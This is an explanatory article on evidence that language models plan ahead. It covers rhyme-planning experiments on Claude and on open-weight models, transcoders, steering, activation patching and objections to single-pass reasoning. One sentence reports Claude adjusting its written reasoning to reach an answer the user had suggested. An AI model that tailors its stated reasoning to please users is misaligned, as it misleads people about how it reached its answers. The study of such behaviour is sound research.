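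For this reason, Pochinkov and colleagues don't conclude that the small Llama model had no outline just because the outlines they decoded were poor. It may have had one that a linear map could not decode. Likewise, the story probes' results at long distances don't show where foresight ends, because few stories have that many events left. At the longest distance tested for each model, only 5 to 12 stories remained.

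*Before the Choice* reports a particularly clear failure on a test fixed in advance. The probe had to identify where a path would have led if the model had chosen it. It got 2% of 293 test pairs right, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's actual choice got 19.5%. Because this simpler method did so much better, the result is stronger evidence about the probe's limits than about the model.

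A later version ruled out the shortcut by elimination and included positive controls, which check that the method can detect information known to be present. Accuracy in the main condition was 52.1%, too close to the 50% expected from guessing to count as a success. Because the controls worked, this failure is stronger evidence than the first that the hidden states tested didn't contain the information in a form this method could read. The information could still be present in another form or elsewhere in the network.

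## Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and changed its hidden states partway through to see how the second line would change. They supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". With greedy decoding and no change to its hidden states, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

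The model could have improvised, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or it could have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line and written toward that word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

### Features and transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's computation into parts whose functions people can work out, rather than training probes.

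The network's own neurons are poor candidates for such parts because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. This may happen because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network with far more units, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of these units respond to something recognizable, such as a word, a rhyme sound or a topic. Researchers call these units **features** and label each one by looking at the passages where it is active and the tokens it makes more likely.

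A **transcoder** is a network of this kind that learns to imitate one of the model's feedforward networks. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way to trace computations inside language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version used on Claude, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output at that layer and every later one:

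aₗ = f(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗaₖ, for k from 1 to l

Here xₗ is the hidden state at layer l, aₗ contains each feature's activity, and f sets any activity below a threshold to zero. The sum ŷₗ is the transcoder's approximation of the feedforward output yₗ. Training adjusts the weights E and D to reduce the squared difference between ŷₗ and yₗ, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of about 235 were active at each token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features left out a considerable part of what the feedforward networks compute.

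### The attribution graph

Replacing the feedforward networks with the transcoder gives a **replacement model**. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a smaller 18-layer model, leaving out easy predictions, and found that its most likely next token matched the original's half of the time. To match the original more closely, they make a separate version for each prompt, which copies the original's attention weights and adds back whatever the transcoder missed as fixed error terms. This version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may compute it differently.

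With the attention weights fixed, the effect of one feature on another is easy to calculate. If a feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to another feature has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to the second feature's input, which is the sum of the contributions from all sources. An **attribution graph** shows features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs as points, with arrows for these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes about 90% of the points but only 20% of the behavior the graph explains. Researchers then group related features by hand.

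The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to a replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. A cross-layer feature can also replace several steps in the original model, and the graph then leaves those steps out.

Researchers therefore test the graph on the real model by **steering**, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states and letting it continue. To inject a word, they add the vector of a feature for that word. To suppress a feature, they set its activity to a negative multiple of its normal value, often −10. Lindsey and colleagues trust changes in the model's output most, because some effects on other features follow automatically from how they intervene.

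### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Starting from the word "rabbit" at the end of the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues traced the arrows backward. An important group of features turned out to be active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The graph showed these steps:

1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with it.
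2. The rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Features for the "ab" sound in "grab" help too.
3. Just before the last word, the "rabbit" features from the line break activate others that make the model more likely to write "rabbit".

The "rabbit" features at the line break seem to be ordinary features that are also active when the model reads about rabbits. There was no sign of a separate set of features for planned words.

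A second graph traced back from "like", the fourth word of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons ending in a noun, and those made "like" more probable. If the graph was accurate, the planned ending influenced a word three places before it.

### Changing the planned word

To test the effect on the last word, the researchers kept "His hunger was like a starving" fixed and changed features only at the line break. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists the most likely endings for each change:

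| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

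When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model almost always produced the other candidate instead. If the steering had only damaged the model, it would probably have produced a wider mix of words. When the researchers changed the rhyme sound, the model produced other animals that could plausibly be starving, so the line still made sense.

The next experiment tested whether the planned word also affects the words before it. This time the model continued from "His hunger was". With "rabbit" suppressed at the line break, it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". It dropped the comparison, which would have made little sense with "habit". This confirms that the features at the line break influenced "like" as well as the last word.

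The researchers then let the model write the whole second line, sampling it 500 times for each change:

| Change at the line break | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%, no other word above 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3% |

These results are more mixed than the single couplet suggests. Even without steering, only about a fifth of the lines ended in "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made that ending rare, but it also made "habit" less common, and more lines ended in "it", such as "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it". The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" therefore depends on how the line begins. Many lines still ended in "it" when both features were suppressed, so the model can evidently produce that rhyme without them.

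The "green" result is stronger evidence that the model adapts the whole line. When the line was already fixed up to "starving", the model ended it with "green" at least 41% of the time, sometimes after adding a word like "gremlin". When the model could write the line from the beginning, it ended with "green" 73% of the time, even though the researchers injected "green" at only a third of the strength. One of these lines was "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

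Lindsey and colleagues also repeated the "green" intervention at each position in turn, and it worked only at the line break. Changing that single position affected a word that the model wrote much later, whereas in the steering experiment on stories, researchers pushed OLMo toward social events at every token.

The researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into the model as it completed a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit," which no longer rhymes but leads naturally to the new word. In another example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the exact word.

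The 70% measures how often the model ends a line with a word that researchers inserted at the preceding line break, not how often the model plans a word itself. The evidence that it does plan words itself comes from the carrot couplet, where researchers found the model's own "rabbit" features and suppressed them.

### What kind of planning this is

The carrot couplet shows planning in all three senses. The features at the line break indicate a likely last word, help cause the model to write it, and influence the words in between. The result therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, forward and backward planning. It also shows that the hidden states at a line break can pass information about a rhyme to later positions, as assumed in the earlier example with "fright" and "night".

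"Rabbit" is the seventh word of the line, so only six words came between the plan and the rhyme. The experiment did not test whether the model had planned a third line or a whole poem. The same study also found another case of working backward, in which the model adjusted its written reasoning to reach an answer the user had suggested.

Lindsey and colleagues stress that the model had two candidates active at once and that shifting the balance between them changed what it wrote. This is a little closer to choosing among alternatives than predicting a single word would be. But they did not show that the model worked out a line for each candidate and compared the two, so the result isn't evidence of search.

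### How far the evidence goes

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the relevant features, or the model may not have planned. Across the whole study, which also covered topics such as arithmetic and medical diagnosis, their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which show that such planning can happen but not how common it is. Maar and colleagues, who tested rhymes in many other models with simpler methods, call the Claude experiment a qualitative study. Joshua Batson, a senior author on the Claude study, was guessing about other settings when he said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* that planning like this is "probably happening all over the place".

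The strength of the steering makes the results harder to interpret. Pushing a feature to −10 times its normal activity creates a state the model would rarely, if ever, reach on its own. The tests show that the features can control how the line ends, but they don't measure how much the model relies on them in normal use.

The attribution graph also leaves part of the plan unexplained because it takes the attention weights as given. It can show that information about "rabbit" moves from the line break to the end of the line, but not why the attention heads move it there. Anthropic also estimated that people need a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

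Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude because they have no access to its weights or hidden states, but they can apply the method to other models. A free program described in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* builds attribution graphs and runs interventions on any model for which someone has trained suitable transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other groups have collaborated to replicate and extend research with these graphs.

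### Newer Claude models

In May 2026, another Anthropic team returned to the carrot couplet with a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model. The first turns a hidden state into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

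At the line break after "grab it", the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. But such descriptions can contain invented details. One for this couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Anthropic says in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that it looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and tries to confirm them by other methods.

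To check the rabbit, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into hidden states, took the difference Δ, and added it to the real hidden state h at the line break:

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so α sets the size of the change relative to h. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may have more influence at another layer or may be spread over several tokens.

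The reused couplet was well known and had been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have memorized its ending during training. The switch to "mouse" still shows that the hidden state at the line break affects what the model writes, but if the model had memorized "rabbit", we could learn little from it about how the model composes a new poem.

A third Anthropic study used a different couplet. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night,". It continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." They examined the hidden states with a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either next or later. For each layer l, it averages how a small change in a hidden state affects the final hidden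 states at the same position and later ones:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a hidden state by Jₗ and converting the result into token scores, as the network does at its top layer, gives a ranked list of words. At the start of the second line, this list already contained "fight".

The researchers then swapped the directions for "fight" and "light" in the hidden states. The model wrote "morning" instead of "coming", and the line ended in "morning light". The planned rhyme had again influenced an earlier word, though only the one directly before it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says the whole line changes, but only the last two words change in the published example. The researchers made the swap at every position, so unlike the 2025 experiment, this one doesn't show that the plan was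 stored at the line break.

In a broader test on Sonnet 4.5, the researchers removed the ten strongest directions of this kind at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The model then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did with nothing removed, but its scores on sentiment recognition and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Its translation and summarization also got worse, so the loss of planned rhymes probably explains only part of the decline in its sonnets.

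## Tests of planning in open-weight models

Researchers outside Anthropic have looked for planning like Claude's in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with seemingly contradictory results. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with as few as one billion weights, while Hanna and Ameisen find that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers tested for different things in different places.

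### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen first studied how models choose between "a" and "an" after unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on 458 descriptions of professions and ordinary things. Claude 4 Sonnet drafted the descriptions, and Hanna and Ameisen checked them by hand and rewrote some. Of the descriptions, 353 should be followed by "a" and 105 by "an".

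"A" is the safer guess because it is more common than "an", both in the test and in English. All five models predicted "a" in over 80% of the cases where it was correct. The two smallest models predicted "a" every time, whatever the noun. Only the 14-billion-parameter model also got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

A second task makes it unlikely that the small models simply did not know the noun. If there were 5 dogs and 4 left, the model should continue with "Now there is 1". Models with fewer than 8 billion weights mostly predicted "are", but they could do the subtraction. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still wrote the right number, as in "there are 1 dog".

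To find out how the larger models choose the article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look for features that represented the upcoming noun and were active at the word "is". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the models less likely to write "an". In cases the models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. Where "a" was correct, the noun features made almost no difference, probably because a model can choose the more common article with little input from them.

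Most of the influence of features such as "accountant" seems to pass through other features, including some that promote a particular article, rather than directly raising the score of a word such as "an". To isolate the direct effect, the researchers repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting the features now made the results worse about as often as it improved them.

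A skeptic could also argue that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word made of several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar features.

The models with 4 and 8 billion weights seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. Many noun features were active when they correctly chose "an", but far fewer when they failed. The ability also varies between tasks. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and few noun features were active. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped noun features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word changed as expected in up to 52% of cases.

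Maar and colleagues changed the choice between "a" and "an" in much smaller models. They asked 23 models questions that suggested an answer such as "an eye" or "a heart", and steered each model toward the other noun at one position near the end of the question. In all 23, the choice of article shifted to match the new noun. But they calculated the steering vectors from questions whose answers differ in both noun and article, so the vectors may have pushed the models directly toward "a" or "an". The experiment lacks the control that Hanna and Ameisen used to separate direct from indirect effects.

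A smaller test on Gemma 3 27B partly addresses the problem. Researchers asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there". Steering toward the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1". The steering vector must therefore also have carried information about the number, though it could have influenced the verb and the number separately.

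### Changing the rhyme

For their main experiment, Maar and colleagues made steering vectors for pairs of rhyme sounds. To steer from "sick" to "pain", for instance, they would average the hidden states at the end of 85 first lines that rhyme with each word, and take the difference:

s = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

Researchers added a steering vector to the hidden state at one layer and one position while the model processed a new first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward the sound "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

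Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the ordinary rhyme did without steering. At the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had its "rabbit" features, steering had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Hanna and Ameisen could also change rhymes in the larger Qwen3 models. They turned down the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and turned up those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed about 60% of its couplets. When its features were changed this way, about 40% of its lines matched the new sound.

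Specific words were harder to control. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the ending of one couplet toward either "light" or "night" by changing the hidden state at the line break. The frequency of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Changing the rhyme shows forward planning but not backward planning, which Maar and colleagues measured with a **regeneration test**:

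1. A model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "brick" by writing "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every".
3. The model completes this fragment, with no sign that it comes from a poem.
4. The researchers count how often the new word rhymes with "brick".

Some sounds are common at the end of any line, so the study compared this rate with how often the model happened to produce the other rhyme sounds tested. In every model, the original sound came up more often than this baseline, which means the words before the rhyme had made it more likely. Lines written under steering favored the new sound about as strongly as ordinary lines favored the original one.

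The regeneration test doesn't show how early the preparation began. A fragment ending in "in the" already favors "night", and a model could choose the rhyme just before writing those two words. The topic of the first line might also contribute, since a poem about fright is likely to mention the night. The steered lines make topic a less likely explanation, because they followed a first line written for a different rhyme.

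In a different test, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one that the model wrote normally and one that it wrote under steering. They then had the model finish each fragment with the first line in place and the steering on. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered fragment. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both.

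Yet steering had changed the words in between. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled line did, but the new words did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

One comparison looks more favorable to backward planning. With steering off, the models used the original rhyme to finish about 60% of the steered fragments and nearly 100% of the original fragments. The second figure is inflated because the test included only couplets that the models had already rhymed successfully.

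The researchers also found signs of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active in the 14-billion-parameter model before it wrote "in the night". When they boosted this kind of feature during an ordinary story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the steered outputs made sense, contained the target word and had wording that prepared for it.

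### Activation patching

Steering adds a vector that researchers have constructed. **Activation patching** instead replaces a hidden state with one that the same model produced on another prompt. Ma and Rui used it on pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word:

1. They run the model on "She felt a sudden sense of fear," and save the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. They run it on "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and insert the saved hidden state at the same position and layer.
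3. The model finishes the second line, and they check whether it rhymes with "fear".

In one successful case, the model continued "and hoped that" with "someone would appear". Because the prompt supplied the line's first three words, the experiment tests which rhyme the model reaches but provides little evidence about whether the line leads up to that rhyme.

Patching can show where the model stores the information it uses. If changing the hidden state at "fright" changes the rhyme but changing the hidden state at the line break doesn't, later positions must get the rhyme sound from "fright" without relying on the line break.

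Ma and Rui first trained probes on 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyming word much better from the line break than from positions in the second line. But patching showed that only one of these three models used this information. The table shows how often the rhyme changed to the new sound when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states in all layers at one position.

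| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching one layer at a time shows that Gemma 3 27B passes the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, where later positions access it. In the early layers, patching the last word changes the rhyme. Around layer 30, this stops working and patching the line break begins to work, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the last word remains the source in every layer.

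Ma and Rui traced the transfer to a few attention heads at the line break that gave the most weight to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the top three had almost no effect. When they replaced the outputs of the top five, letting only information from the last word change them, the rhyme changed in 57% of cases, about 90% of the 63% peak. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads or of the feedforward networks had no effect.

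These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% peak is 48% to 78%. But a steering experiment with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

Maar and colleagues studied how models use the rhyme when generating the second line of a couplet. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They examined four couplets at a point where steering changed how the line continued. They then turned steering off and replaced only these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run.

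| Second line so far | Without steering | With steering | Effect recovered by two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| And stood for years, enduring | every trick | sun and rain | 89% |
| Now he's laid upon the floor, | in vain | quite sick | 59% |
| Soaring above | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | 93% |
| Echoing whispers of legends, though the | day and the night | ages they sing | 66% |

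The last column compares token scores. In the first couplet, "every" originally scored 2.6 points higher than "sun". Steering put "sun" ahead by 5.48 points, and patching only the two heads put it ahead by 4.61. The heads therefore produced 7.21 of the 8.08 points of change, or 89%. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near the end of the second. Four hand-picked examples can't show how often the model relies on these heads.

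Even Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend entirely on the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to it, the model still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well. It also did so when they blocked only the last word, but it failed when they blocked both, so it can apparently use either source if the other is missing.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no such role for the line break in four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the hidden state at the line break in every layer led to the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The hidden states contained some information about the last word of the preceding line, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

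Jacopin also injected features at the line break, which strongly affected the next word but not the end of the line. When the injected word was "around", Gemma began 703 of 720 lines with it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the original rhyme.

Steering increased the number of lines rhyming with "around" from 21 to 38, but that count included lines that repeated the injected word. Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number of rhymes fell from 17 to 0. Steering experiments can therefore overstate planning if they count the injected word as a success.

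### Planning and improvising in code

Writing a program often commits a model to code it will write later. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested Gemma 2 2B for planning on 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version could solve. It used sparse autoencoders, which extract features much as transcoders do.

In the study, a feature counted as planning only if it promoted a later token that wasn't in the prompt. Subtracting the feature also had to change the next token and at least one token between that and the later token, and stop the later token from appearing. A feature for a token counted as improvisation if it mattered only immediately before the model wrote that token.

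One exercise was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the solution contains `x[1]`. A feature that promotes "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When researchers subtracted that feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the rule. In another exercise, the correct formula was n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Subtracting a feature for "2" before the formula began made the model write an incorrect function.

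The study found planning in 13 of the 60 exercises and improvisation in 11. The other 36 received neither label. In some ambiguous cases the later token was already in the prompt, and in others steering turned the output into nonsense.

Even the 13 positive cases are not certain evidence of planning. According to the study, some features promote the later token along with nine others unrelated to the task. Tokens like "1" and "2" are also common in code, so subtracting such a feature might disrupt a program for reasons unrelated to a plan.

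The base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In the formula exercise, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model found the right formula. The base model could apparently plan but sometimes followed a bad plan.

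The same study tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the carrot couplet from the Claude experiment. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met the conditions for planning, and features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The model seems to have found a good rhyme without planning it, by combining cues about sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab it".

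### Why the results differ

The studies use the word "planning" for different results:

| Study | Models, in billions of weights | Test of planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 14 | A feature causes a later word or rhyme and makes the words before it fit | "An" reliable only at 14; rhymes can be steered, but the words before them don't fit better |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 | Steering the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line favors its rhyme even without the first | Found in all models, more weakly in small ones |
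| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | Only in Gemma 3 27B |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma 2, 2 | Subtracting a feature removes a later token and changes the tokens before it | 13 of 60 code exercises, but not the carrot couplet |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 | Changing the line break changes the rhyme | Not found |

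The findings that planning is "present from one billion" parameters and "rare at 14 billion" conflict mostly because the two tests of backward planning differ. Maar and colleagues test whether a line still favors its rhyme more than chance would predict after the first line is removed. A small preference is enough, and it may come entirely from the last two or three words. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a steered line makes the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line does. Because they leave the steering on, the model may produce the new rhyme after either one, which could hide a small advantage of the steered line.

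Both results can therefore be true of the same model. If the model writes most of the line freely and then settles on a phrase like "in the night", the regeneration test will detect that phrase. But the model won't have done what Hanna and Ameisen were looking for in couplets, which is to plan the whole line.

The two studies also chose positions differently. Maar and colleagues chose the position and layer where steering worked best in each model, and steering at the last word worked in all of them. Ma and Rui looked for a planning site at the line break. Their findings agree quite well. Both found that the last word controls the rhyme in a wide range of models and that Gemma 3 27B also uses the line break. The only other model that Maar and colleagues could steer at the line break was Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

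Hanna and Ameisen's result for couplets is also specific to Qwen3, which doesn't rhyme especially well. In Maar and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with one billion weights rhymed slightly better than instruction-tuned Qwen3 with eight billion. Another model with 14 billion weights might have planned its rhymes better.

### Does planning increase with model size?

Within several model families, larger models show more signs of planning. Larger Qwen3 models choose "an" more reliably, and Maar and colleagues' measures of planning generally rise with size. In Gemma 3, the probe did better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest.

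But size can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B, yet it makes almost no use of the line break for rhymes. Ma and Rui don't know whether the difference comes from the architecture or the training.

Training after pretraining also seems to affect the results, though not always in the same direction. Instruction-tuned models rhymed more consistently than base models in Maar and colleagues' tests. Hanna and Ameisen found that instruction tuning greatly improved the choice between "is" and "are" but slightly worsened the choice between "a" and "an".

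Steering results are difficult to compare across models because the same setting can steer one model much more strongly than another. Jacopin repeated Maar and colleagues' method on three models and found that the steering vector was about 4 units long in one Llama model and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying both vectors by 1.5 doesn't make them equally strong, so a difference in steering success doesn't necessarily mean the models plan differently.

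Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent a later word and also learn how that word should affect the ones before it, which works differently for articles and couplets. Models may first learn simpler ways to reduce the training loss. Teacher forcing also reduces the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct article before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning might increase that pressure, since a model trained on its own output has to continue from the tokens it generated.

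### Is rereading a rhyme word planning?

Most of these models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they need it. Hanna and Ameisen's feature graphs show how this works in the larger Qwen3 models, which write much of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect that the line is about to finish direct attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the rhyme sound then become active in the second line, and the model picks a word that fits.

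When the researchers boosted the features for an approaching line ending, the models produced a rhyme more than two words early. When the researchers suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had rhymed before.

If the sound of "fright" affects only the choice of the last word, the model is improvising, like a person who glances back at the first line before choosing a rhyme. The model doesn't need to have chosen an ending beforehand, because "fright" stays in the text and the model can refer to it at any time. Changing the hidden state at "fright" then mainly changes the sound the model has to match, much as replacing the word in the prompt would.

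A model would also read a stored plan through attention, so the use of attention doesn't rule out planning. The more important questions are when the model reads the rhyme sound and how it uses it. If "-ight" leads the model to write "bathed in a golden" before "light", the model is choosing words to reach a goal, even though the first line supplied that goal. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning allows the goal to be a concept, which could include a rhyme sound. The regeneration test suggests that all 23 models prepare for the rhyme in this way, even if only over the last few words.

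Storing the rhyme at the line break isn't enough to show planning, because the five attention heads in Gemma 3 27B may only be copying the sound of "fright" there. Claude's "rabbit" features are stronger evidence because the first line didn't contain that word, so the model had to come up with it.

In the experiment with "light" and "night", steering Gemma 3 27B at the line break changed how often it used each word by up to 50 percentage points. The two words have the same rhyme sound, so copying that sound could not determine which one the model used. This suggests that the line break can influence the choice of a particular word in this model too, although the reported result covers only one couplet.

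## Written reasoning and the limits of a single pass

Finding a rhyme for "fright" takes little computation. Many other problems take dozens or hundreds of steps, each depending on the one before, but a model chooses each token in a single forward pass. Some researchers have argued that this limit alone prevents a language model from reasoning or planning.

### The fixed-computation objection

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) states that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Its example is a yes/no question about whether a theorem follows from a list of statements in first-order logic, a formal language for claims about "all" and "some". If the theorem follows, a program that searches for a proof will eventually find one. If it doesn't,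 the search may never end, and no program can recognize every such case. A hard question can therefore take arbitrarily long to settle, but a model that has to answer in one word spends no longer on it than on an easy one.

The example proves less than it seems to, because anyone who has to answer by a deadline, including a human logician, will get some of these questions wrong. "Constant time" is also only approximate, since attention does more arithmetic as the text gets longer.

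A model can take longer over hard questions by writing out its reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues objected in a footnote that this changes the original prompt or the training. Their objection was partly convincing in 2024, when users often had to ask for intermediate steps. Reasoning models now write these steps without being asked and usually write more for harder questions, so the computation per question varies even though the computation per token is still limited.

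The same paper reported poor results on PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles. In one type, Blocksworld, the model has to find moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, solved 356 of 600 puzzles, and GPT-4o solved 213. The researchers then disguised the puzzles by giving the objects and moves misleading names. Claude 3 Opus solved none of these, or 8 when the prompt included a worked example, and no model solved more than 26 of the 600. New names make no difference to an ordinary planning program, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving plans similar to ones they had seen. They proposed using language models to suggest plans and separate programs to check them.

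### A sum in one pass

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, attributed some odd failures of an early GPT-4 to next-word prediction. When asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, the model answered 88 instead of 92. It got only 58% of such sums right when all four numbers had a single digit. When told to write down the intermediate steps first, it got every sum right, even with numbers up to 40.

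In principle, a network can solve this sum in one pass. Lower layers can compute 7 × 4 = 28 and 8 × 8 = 64 in parallel, and higher layers can add the results. Only two operations have to happen in sequence, and even small transformers have a dozen layers. GPT-4 therefore probably made the mistake because training had not taught it to do the sum reliably without writing out the steps, rather than because a single pass is too short.

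A chain of operations is harder to fit into one pass. Suppose a model has to start with 7, double it, subtract 5, multiply by 3 and add 4. Imagine a very small network with six layers that needs two layers for each operation:

| Operation | Result | Answering at once | Writing each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double 7 | 14 | layers 1 and 2 | first pass |
| Subtract 5 | 9 | layers 3 and 4 | second pass |
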